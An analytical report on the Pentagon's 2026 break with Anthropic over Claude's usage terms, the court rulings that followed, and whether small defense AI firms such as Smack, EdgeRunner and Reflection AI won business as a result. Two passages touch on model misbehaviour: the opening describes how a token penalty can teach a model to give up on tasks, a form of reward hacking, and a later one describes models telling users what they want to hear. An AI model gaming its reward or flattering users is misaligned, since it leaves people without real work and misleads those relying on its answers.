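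Reflection's main technical claim is that Beam is three to four times as efficient as other Western open models. A model writes in tokens, which are fragments of words, and each one takes computing power. In reinforcement learning, Reflection rewarded Beam for finishing tasks and penalized it for using more tokens than it needed. Antonoglou told Marshall that a naive version of this penalty teaches a model not to solve the task, because giving up takes fewer tokens than working. Reflection addressed this by having Beam make more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, until it learned to solve tasks correctly without using unnecessary tokens.

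Using fewer tokens could matter on a classified network, where the military can't add chips quickly. If one model needs 30,000 tokens to summarize a batch of intelligence reports and another needs 10,000, the same server can handle three times as many batches with the second, provided both generate tokens at the same speed. However, Reflection chose the models in its efficiency chart, which leaves out DeepSeek.

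Beam is too large to replace an on-device model like EdgeRunner's. It has 501 billion parameters, and although it uses only 23 billion of them for each token, the computer has to hold them all. At four bits per parameter, a common degree of compression, they take up about 250 gigabytes, compared with about ten for EdgeRunner's 20-billion-parameter model. A headquarters with a server could run Beam without an outside connection, but the model wouldn't fit on a soldier's ordinary laptop.

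The license makes it unclear what the Pentagon's agreement with Reflection is for. Since 16 October, any officer with a suitable computer and an authorization to operate has been free to use Beam for any lawful purpose without signing a contract or telling Reflection. The company could still sell help with installing the model, training it on military data and updating it. No contract for such help, and no delivery to the Pentagon, appears to have become public by early December.

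Small defense firms may get more from Beam than the Pentagon does. If Tarn Logistics, the hypothetical maker of convoy-planning software, sold through GSA, it would have to investigate who controls the open-weight model in its product, which is easier when the developer is American. Tarn could also meet GSA's reporting rules more easily, because Reflection has published tools for measuring how customization affects performance and safeguards, according to *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026). Tarn would still struggle to explain what data the model was trained on if Reflection keeps its datasets private, as it planned to in 2025.

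Government work is not yet much of a business for Reflection. FutureSearch describes the company's public-sector deals, including one with the Department of Energy that covers 17 national laboratories, as memoranda that set no price. Its middle forecast for Reflection's revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million a year, enough to pay for 12 days of rent at Colossus 2. The top of its range, $380 million, would cover less than three months. The Pentagon agreement is probably worth more to Reflection as a recommendation to other customers and investors than as a source of income.

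Reflection may not stay independent either. Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from 10 October that the two companies were in early talks about an investment or a sale. One possible outcome was that Nvidia would hire Reflection's staff and license its technology without buying the company, which might avoid a long regulatory review. Neither company seems to have announced a deal since. If Nvidia does hire the staff, the Pentagon's two new open-model suppliers, Nvidia and Reflection, will in effect become one.

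### Senator Warren's letter

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth on 6 July 2026. She asked what criteria the Pentagon had used and why it had chosen Reflection when the company had not yet released a model. She also asked whether any official had communicated with Donald Trump Jr., or anyone representing him, about the award.

She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and an explanation of any differences among them. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic in February, and whether OpenAI's language had changed since then. A yes on narrower terms would be especially awkward for the Pentagon, because it would suggest that officials could have accepted some limits from Anthropic.

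Hegseth's deadline was 20 July. Warren also asked seven of the companies, including Reflection, to publish their contracts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026). OpenAI was not one of the seven, but Warren had written to it in March. No answer from the Pentagon or Reflection appears to have become public.

Warren's letter offers no evidence that Trump Jr. played any part in the award. The known connection is that 1789 Capital was one of a dozen named investors in Reflection's October 2025 round, about seven months before the agreement. Nvidia, also a Pentagon supplier, put in about two-fifths of that round, so it had a larger stake in Reflection's success than 1789 Capital did and probably easier access to the officials choosing the firms.

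The suspicion rests mostly on 1789 Capital's investments in other companies. Raskin (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee to Trump Jr. and his partners, says the firm's assets have grown from about $150 million to more than $3 billion since Trump Jr. joined in November 2024. Its main example is Vulcan Elements, a rare-earth company that received a $620 million Pentagon loan after 1789 Capital had invested. The letter cites reporting that a White House adviser initiated the loan request. It alleges corruption and demands 1789 Capital's records, but does not mention Reflection.

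When ProPublica asked about Vulcan, a spokesperson for Trump Jr. said that Trump Jr. does not talk to federal officials about companies he has invested in. If that is true in general, it applies to Reflection too. 1789 Capital also denied any role in the Vulcan loan.

Reflection's selection is much easier to defend than Vulcan's loan, because the Pentagon is not known to have paid Reflection anything, and Michael had a plausible reason for wanting an open-model company. Still, Nvidia and OpenAI were on the list and had already released open-weight models. The Pentagon could have waited until October and tested Beam before announcing an agreement, or published its criteria.

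The Pentagon also seems to have few ways of reassuring anyone. In March, its response to an earlier letter showed no protections against the risk of Trump family corruption in defense contracts, according to Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Following New Pentagon Response, Warren and Blumenthal Press Hegseth* (2026). This is the interpretation of Warren, a determined opponent of the administration. In August, she took the broader complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026).

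### webAI, IntelliGenesis and Scale AI

Reporters looking for alternatives to Claude found other firms besides Smack and EdgeRunner, including webAI and IntelliGenesis. Both appeared alongside Smack in an early March Defense One article about military-specific AI. It was published within about a week of Hegseth's declaration against Anthropic, so it shows what these firms were pitching rather than contracts they had won.

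WebAI wants to sell models to the military for specific jobs, such as planning logistics, maintaining equipment or analyzing intelligence. Jason Rathje, who runs its public-sector division, is a former Air Force acquisitions officer who co-founded the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital. He should know better than most founders how long the military takes to move from a prototype to a purchase. He told Defense One that defense organizations want "sovereignty", which he defined as control over the model, the data and the infrastructure. A vendor that gives up control of all three has as little say as EdgeRunner over how its model is used.

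IntelliGenesis, a defense AI and cybersecurity firm, is working on a different weakness of language models, their tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Pete Walker, its chief innovation officer, is a retired Navy commander with a doctorate in cognitive science. He wants models to challenge the assumptions in a question before answering it.

Suppose an intelligence officer tells a model that the enemy has moved fuel to the border, so an attack is coming, and asks which road the enemy will take. A model that accepted the officer's conclusion would pick a road. The model Walker has in mind would first offer other explanations for the fuel, such as an exercise, a bluff or a retreat by truck. This would be useful in a headquarters where staff have already settled on a conclusion, though people would soon get annoyed with a model that questioned every premise and start ignoring it. Walker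 described the work as research that still needs doing, so IntelliGenesis may have little to sell yet.

Defense One gives no military customer, contract value or usage terms for either company. It quotes an investor, Sherman Williams of AIN Ventures, who said he was seeing strong demand from Special Operations Command and Indo-Pacific Command, which runs American forces in the Pacific. Williams backs defense startups, so he has the same interest in reporting a surge in demand as the three chief executives in Stone's article.

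Williams said these startups take open models, adapt them to military work and make them usable on classified or badly connected networks, rather than trying to train better models than OpenAI. He argued that a model 85 percent as capable as GPT-5 is better if soldiers can't reach GPT-5's data center, and pointed to Iran's targeting of an Amazon data center in Bahrain. By his account, most of these firms depend on someone else publishing a good open model. That makes Reflection more a possible supplier to them than a rival.

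Scale AI has the largest contract of these other firms, at $500 million. It became known for preparing the data that other companies use to train their models, and it also builds AI applications for the military. It isn't a small firm, since Meta paid more than $14 billion for just under half of it in 2025. If the $500 million is a ceiling, as Anthropic's $200 million was, the Pentagon may have committed far less.

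### Who asked for limits

Anthropic is the only company known to have lost Pentagon work in 2026 because it insisted on limits. OpenAI asked for limits and says it got them, though Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* observed that Sam Altman's promise of "human responsibility for the use of force" is close to what Pentagon policy already required. Google signed despite objections from its employees.

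No small firm seems to have publicly declined military work or asked for restrictions on it. This is partly because founders such as Markoff and Saltsman are veterans who started their firms to serve the military, and people who strongly object to that are unlikely to apply for jobs there. Small firms also have more to lose financially. Anthropic could give up a $200 million agreement and continue its commercial business, but a company with 20 employees and one type of customer would probably have to close if it refused military work.

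A refusal could also go unnoticed, because a startup that quietly drops its bid after reading the terms leaves no contract or announcement. In her letter, Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had negotiated with any other AI companies without reaching agreement, which ones, and why the talks failed. His answer would have been the easiest way to learn of such refusals.

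## Who replaced Claude, and whether the break caused the small firms' gains

OpenAI and xAI, two of the labs that had signed Pentagon agreements alongside Anthropic in 2025, took over the best-known part of Claude's classified work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, reports that on 6 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. That set a deadline of 2 September.

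Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said in May that he couldn't simply switch to other models because connecting a model to a classified system takes a lot of work, and the Pentagon had done that work for only one vendor. Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* reports his promise that this would not happen again. Rand Waldron, a vice president at Oracle, told the same reporters that officials "want to replace Anthropic with four model providers". The plan suits Oracle, which rents out the computers that run such models. The plan offers less to startups, since four large labs would be enough to carry it out.

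By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him as saying that Maven, the Palantir system through which the military had used Claude to analyze intelligence, had switched "months ago". Michael named ChatGPT and Grok as the models now in Maven but didn't name any small firm.

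Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was in charge of the switch, so he had a strong reason to say so. Another official, who asked Vincent for anonymity, said that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed the government's setup. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, didn't let users build agents or connect a model to their email, restrictions that a better model wouldn't remove.

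The Pentagon narrowly missed its September deadline. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's Spanish version of the story, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Outsiders can't inspect classified networks to confirm this. Some traces of Claude probably remain, because contractors had sold the government products built with Claude's help, and replacing the model inside Maven doesn't remove code that Claude wrote for another program.

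### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. The injunction it won in March suspended only one. On 8 April, the day before Defense News published Stone's report on the small firms, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

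On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in the other case. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The day after the Pentagon finalized the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract. Lin thought it odd that he wrote this to a company he had just called an unacceptable threat to national security.

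According to her order, Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government's version of the model gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring system couldn't block anything.

That undermined the Pentagon's main argument. On 17 March Michael had declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and warned only about future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it didn't trust the company.

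Lin's ruling let the Pentagon choose any vendor it liked, but did not let it bar its contractors from all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a think tank statement, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential tool. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude, which Lin allowed, but a poor reason to stop a shipbuilder from using Claude in its accounts department.

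On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The 2018 law behind it defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone will sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the system to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that this requires hostile intent. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" as skillfully operating or controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. The ruling depended on what Anthropic did, whatever its reasons, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that had filed a brief supporting the company.

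Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had written the law to stop spies and saboteurs. The wording gives her some support, because a person who sabotages a system or maliciously alters it means harm. Extracting data is less clear, since a careless company might do that too. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor counts as a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

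Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A contract clause that Anthropic can't enforce remotely won't stop a model during an operation. A refusal might, but refusals come from a model's training and filters rather than the contract. In EdgeRunner's test, OpenAI's model refused far more often than Claude did.

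Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It said in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and the court does not seem to have decided since then. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

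### What the rulings mean for a small contractor

Tarn Logistics, the hypothetical maker of convoy-planning software, wants to build Claude into the product it sells to the Army. Its engineers use Claude to write code for that product, and its bookkeeper uses Claude for invoices.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of the Army product. The August ruling protects the bookkeeper's use of Claude, because it struck down the ban on unrelated business. The engineers' position is unclear, since their code ends up on a military system but Claude doesn't. Tarn could pay a lawyer to work this out, but buying a different coding tool is probably cheaper. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

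The September ruling matters more if Tarn wants a usage limit of its own. Suppose it offered the Army a contract that forbade using the convoy planner to move detained civilians. Before the ruling, Tarn's main worry would have been losing that sale. Now the Pentagon could argue that the clause makes Tarn a supply-chain risk, and Tarn could also lose other Pentagon contracts and its subcontracting work. The Pentagon may never do this to a company with 20 employees, but a founder with only one kind of customer wouldn't want to take that risk.

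Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will be more careful about publicizing their disputes with the Pentagon. That would make it even harder to learn whether any small firm has asked for limits. The ruling can't have caused the spring increase in business, because it came six months later.

### Did the break raise demand?

Anthropic's usage terms explain the small firms' gains only if the break raised demand for these firms, that demand led to contracts, and the buyers cared about the terms.

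Demand probably rose. Three chief executives and an investor said so, and some of their claims were specific. The Navy, for example, could easily have contradicted EdgeRunner's account of more frequent meetings if it were false. Smack added 32 employees between April and August, but a startup that has just raised money tends to hire whether or not demand has increased. We don't know how large the increase was, because no military buyer has published a count of inquiries or demonstrations.

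It is much harder to show that the break caused the small firms' gains. Tyler Saltsman of EdgeRunner told Reuters that he couldn't prove the dispute had sped up his Space Force contract. He was right to be cautious, because a contract pending for more than a year may be signed in any month, regardless of the dispute.

Andrew Markoff of Smack goes further, saying the fallout led to conversations in the spring in which the Marine Corps and the Navy pressed Smack to speed up production, according to Stone. But he explained the urgency by describing a future war against a major power in which troops couldn't count on sending data back to a headquarters. The Pentagon had that worry long before it quarreled with Anthropic.

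The war with Iran is the hardest rival explanation to separate from the break, because it began on Saturday 28 February, the day after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If a general first called Smack in March, the date alone can't show which event prompted the call. The war used up munitions, which is a good reason to want software that helps the military use them more effectively. Iran also targeted an Amazon data center in Bahrain, which is a good reason to want models that work offline.

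The firms' products offer a rough way to separate the effects of the break and the war. If the Pentagon mainly needed to replace Claude, the firms with the closest substitutes should have gained most. EdgeRunner's language models are the closest, since they answer questions and summarize reports. Smack's Omega schedules strikes, which Markoff says models like Claude can't do. Yet Smack has announced more paid work since the break than EdgeRunner has. This is some evidence that the war, rather than the break, caused the gains, but two companies are a tiny sample, and Smack may have a better product or salespeople.

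The break could still have helped Smack indirectly. An officer who had just seen the Pentagon struggle to remove its only classified model might have started asking about other suppliers, even for unrelated software. The unnamed technologist whom Reuters cited in April described roughly this. But the Pentagon had begun to diversify before the break, when it signed four labs in July 2025. Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic".

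The demand for any lawful use in Hegseth's January memo led to Anthropic's exclusion, but the memo's orders on speed and modular systems could have helped the small firms even without the break. The memo came out seven weeks before the break, early enough for its orders to have started reaching contracting offices by spring.

The Pentagon has also been trying to help startups in ways that have little to do with Anthropic. Vincent (2026), in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*, reports one such plan from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Slow clearances are an obstacle for startups, and Anthropic's own Top Secret clearance took 18 months. Officials announced the plan in September, too late to explain the small firms' busy spring, but it suggests that the Pentagon would have sought them out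 even without the break.

Investors were already funding small military AI firms before the break. Smack's backers had evidently settled its $32 million round before the declaration against Anthropic. In July, the military cybersecurity startup Cathedral raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion (Edwards, 2026, *Cyber Startup Cathedral Raises $160M at $1.4B Valuation*). Cathedral doesn't sell a replacement for Claude either. The break may have made the later rounds easier or larger, since a famous dispute over military AI helps founders pitch to investors.

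The break probably brought the small firms some extra calls and meetings. The people who received the calls thought so, and it would be strange if such a public quarrel had made no difference. There is no good way to tell whether it caused most of the increase or only a little.

### From interest to contracts

Much of what the small firms announced after the break continued something they had started earlier.

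| Firm | Before 27 February 2026 | After 27 February 2026 | How much looks new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smack | Marine Corps contract, March 2025; prototype delivered by October 2025 | Two prototype contracts, July; Special Operations Command agreement, October | The October agreement |
| EdgeRunner | Joined the Pentagon's Tradewinds marketplace, April 2025; in use with special operators, August 2025; research agreements, October 2025 | Space Force contract, April; Navy approval for Secret data, June; model built with the Army, August | The speed of the Navy's approval, and perhaps the Army model |
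| Second Front | Authorization for IL5, 2025 | Expanded Air Force cloud deal, May | Little, since the partnership already existed |
| Reflection AI | $2 billion funding round, October 2025 | Classified-network agreement, May | The agreement, though no payment is known |

Smack's agreement with Special Operations Command, apparently a new customer, is the contract most likely to have resulted from the break. But the command was already working with EdgeRunner in August 2025, so its interest in small AI firms predates the break. The agreement also took seven months from first interest to signature, which is a long time for an urgent purchase, though perhaps quick by Pentagon standards.

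The Navy's approval of EdgeRunner, which Saltsman had predicted, fits the story nearly as well, but it isn't a purchase.

A production contract would be much better evidence than any of these, but neither Smack nor EdgeRunner seems to have announced one. This doesn't prove the demand was shallow, because even a general who became convinced in March 2026 might have had to wait until fiscal 2028 for a new budget line. The break could still lead to production contracts, but by then its effect will be even harder to separate from that of other events.

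### How large the awards are

The small firms' gains are far smaller than what the Pentagon has offered other companies, and the larger awards went to companies that weren't replacing Claude. Agile Defense won a $100 million prototype agreement in July to provide AI tools and training to the two commands that defend North America (Jamison, 2026, *Agile Defense Lands $100M OTA for Workforce AI Tool*). Slingshot Aerospace received $69.2 million for training and mission rehearsal (Military Embedded Systems, *AI-powered mission readiness contract signed for U.S. Space Force*). The startup Kaizen, which makes software to simplify clumsy military workflows, got an Army agreement in October (Lawrence, 2026, *After developing Pentagon’s counter-drone marketplace, Kaizen nabs $49M IDIQ from Army*).

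| Company | What the Pentagon is buying | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | AI applications and data work | $500 million |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Prototypes for many kinds of military work, 2025 | Up to $200 million each |
| Agile Defense | AI tools and training for two commands | $100 million |
| Slingshot Aerospace | AI training and mission rehearsal for the Space Force | $69.2 million |
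| Kaizen | Workflow software for the Army | Up to $49 million over five years |
| Smack | Omega prototype for Special Operations Command | Up to $7.5 million |
| Smack | Two prototypes announced in July | "More than seven figures" together |
| EdgeRunner | Agents for the Space Force | Not public |
| Reflection AI | Permission to bring models to classified networks | None published |

These figures are not all comparable. Kaizen's ceiling averages $9.8 million a year, close to Smack's $7.5 million if Smack's agreement lasts about a year. A ceiling is also a poor guide to what a company will receive. Smack started with $75,000, less than a good engineer's annual salary, if Special Operations Command committed only one percent at signing, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

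Actual payments would be a better measure than ceilings, but neither Smack nor EdgeRunner seems to have published any. Going by public figures, Smack has raised more from investors since the break than it has won in military agreements. Its August round alone raised $61 million. Smack has valued its agreements at "more than seven figures," and even if that means $10 million, the round was several times larger.

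Kaizen, Slingshot and Agile Defense won larger awards than Smack and EdgeRunner in the same year without selling a substitute for Claude, and nobody seems to have attributed those awards to the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon was evidently willing to spend a lot on AI from lesser-known companies regardless of the break. Smack and EdgeRunner may simply have received a small share of that spending and had a story that interested reporters more.

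### Were the usage terms the reason?

The link between the usage terms and the small firms' contracts has the least support. There appears to be no public statement from an officer, or public contract document, indicating that the Pentagon chose Smack or EdgeRunner because the firm accepted any lawful use. Hegseth did raise the terms with Anthropic when they met on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. But OpenAI, Google and xAI have also accepted some version of any lawful use. A buyer who cared only about the terms could go to any of them, so the terms can't explain why anyone would choose a startup.

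The courts disagree on whether the terms were the reason for Anthropic's exclusion. Lin concluded that officials were punishing the company for criticizing them in public. The appeals court's majority rejected this and said the Pentagon had acted reasonably because Anthropic wouldn't allow the two uses. If Lin is right, a company that had the same limits but kept quiet might have lost its contract without being blacklisted.

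A related concern, control, does favor some small firms. EdgeRunner and Smack can't switch off software on the military's own machines, which would have appealed to a buyer who believed Michael's declaration of 17 March. The advantage is smaller if the buyer is worried about harmful updates, because small firms also have to send updates and have fewer people to check them.

Anthropic's limits were also narrower than the publicity suggested. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and the company had agreed to drop most of its other restrictions. A small firm's looser terms would therefore matter only to a customer who wanted one of the two uses Anthropic still forbade, or wanted the option.

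Nothing public shows that any customer hired Smack or EdgeRunner for either purpose. EdgeRunner's Space Force agents are meant to help officials with purchasing, which Anthropic's limits would have allowed. The closest case is Alpha, the display that Smack also wants to use with autonomous systems. It was still in development in August.
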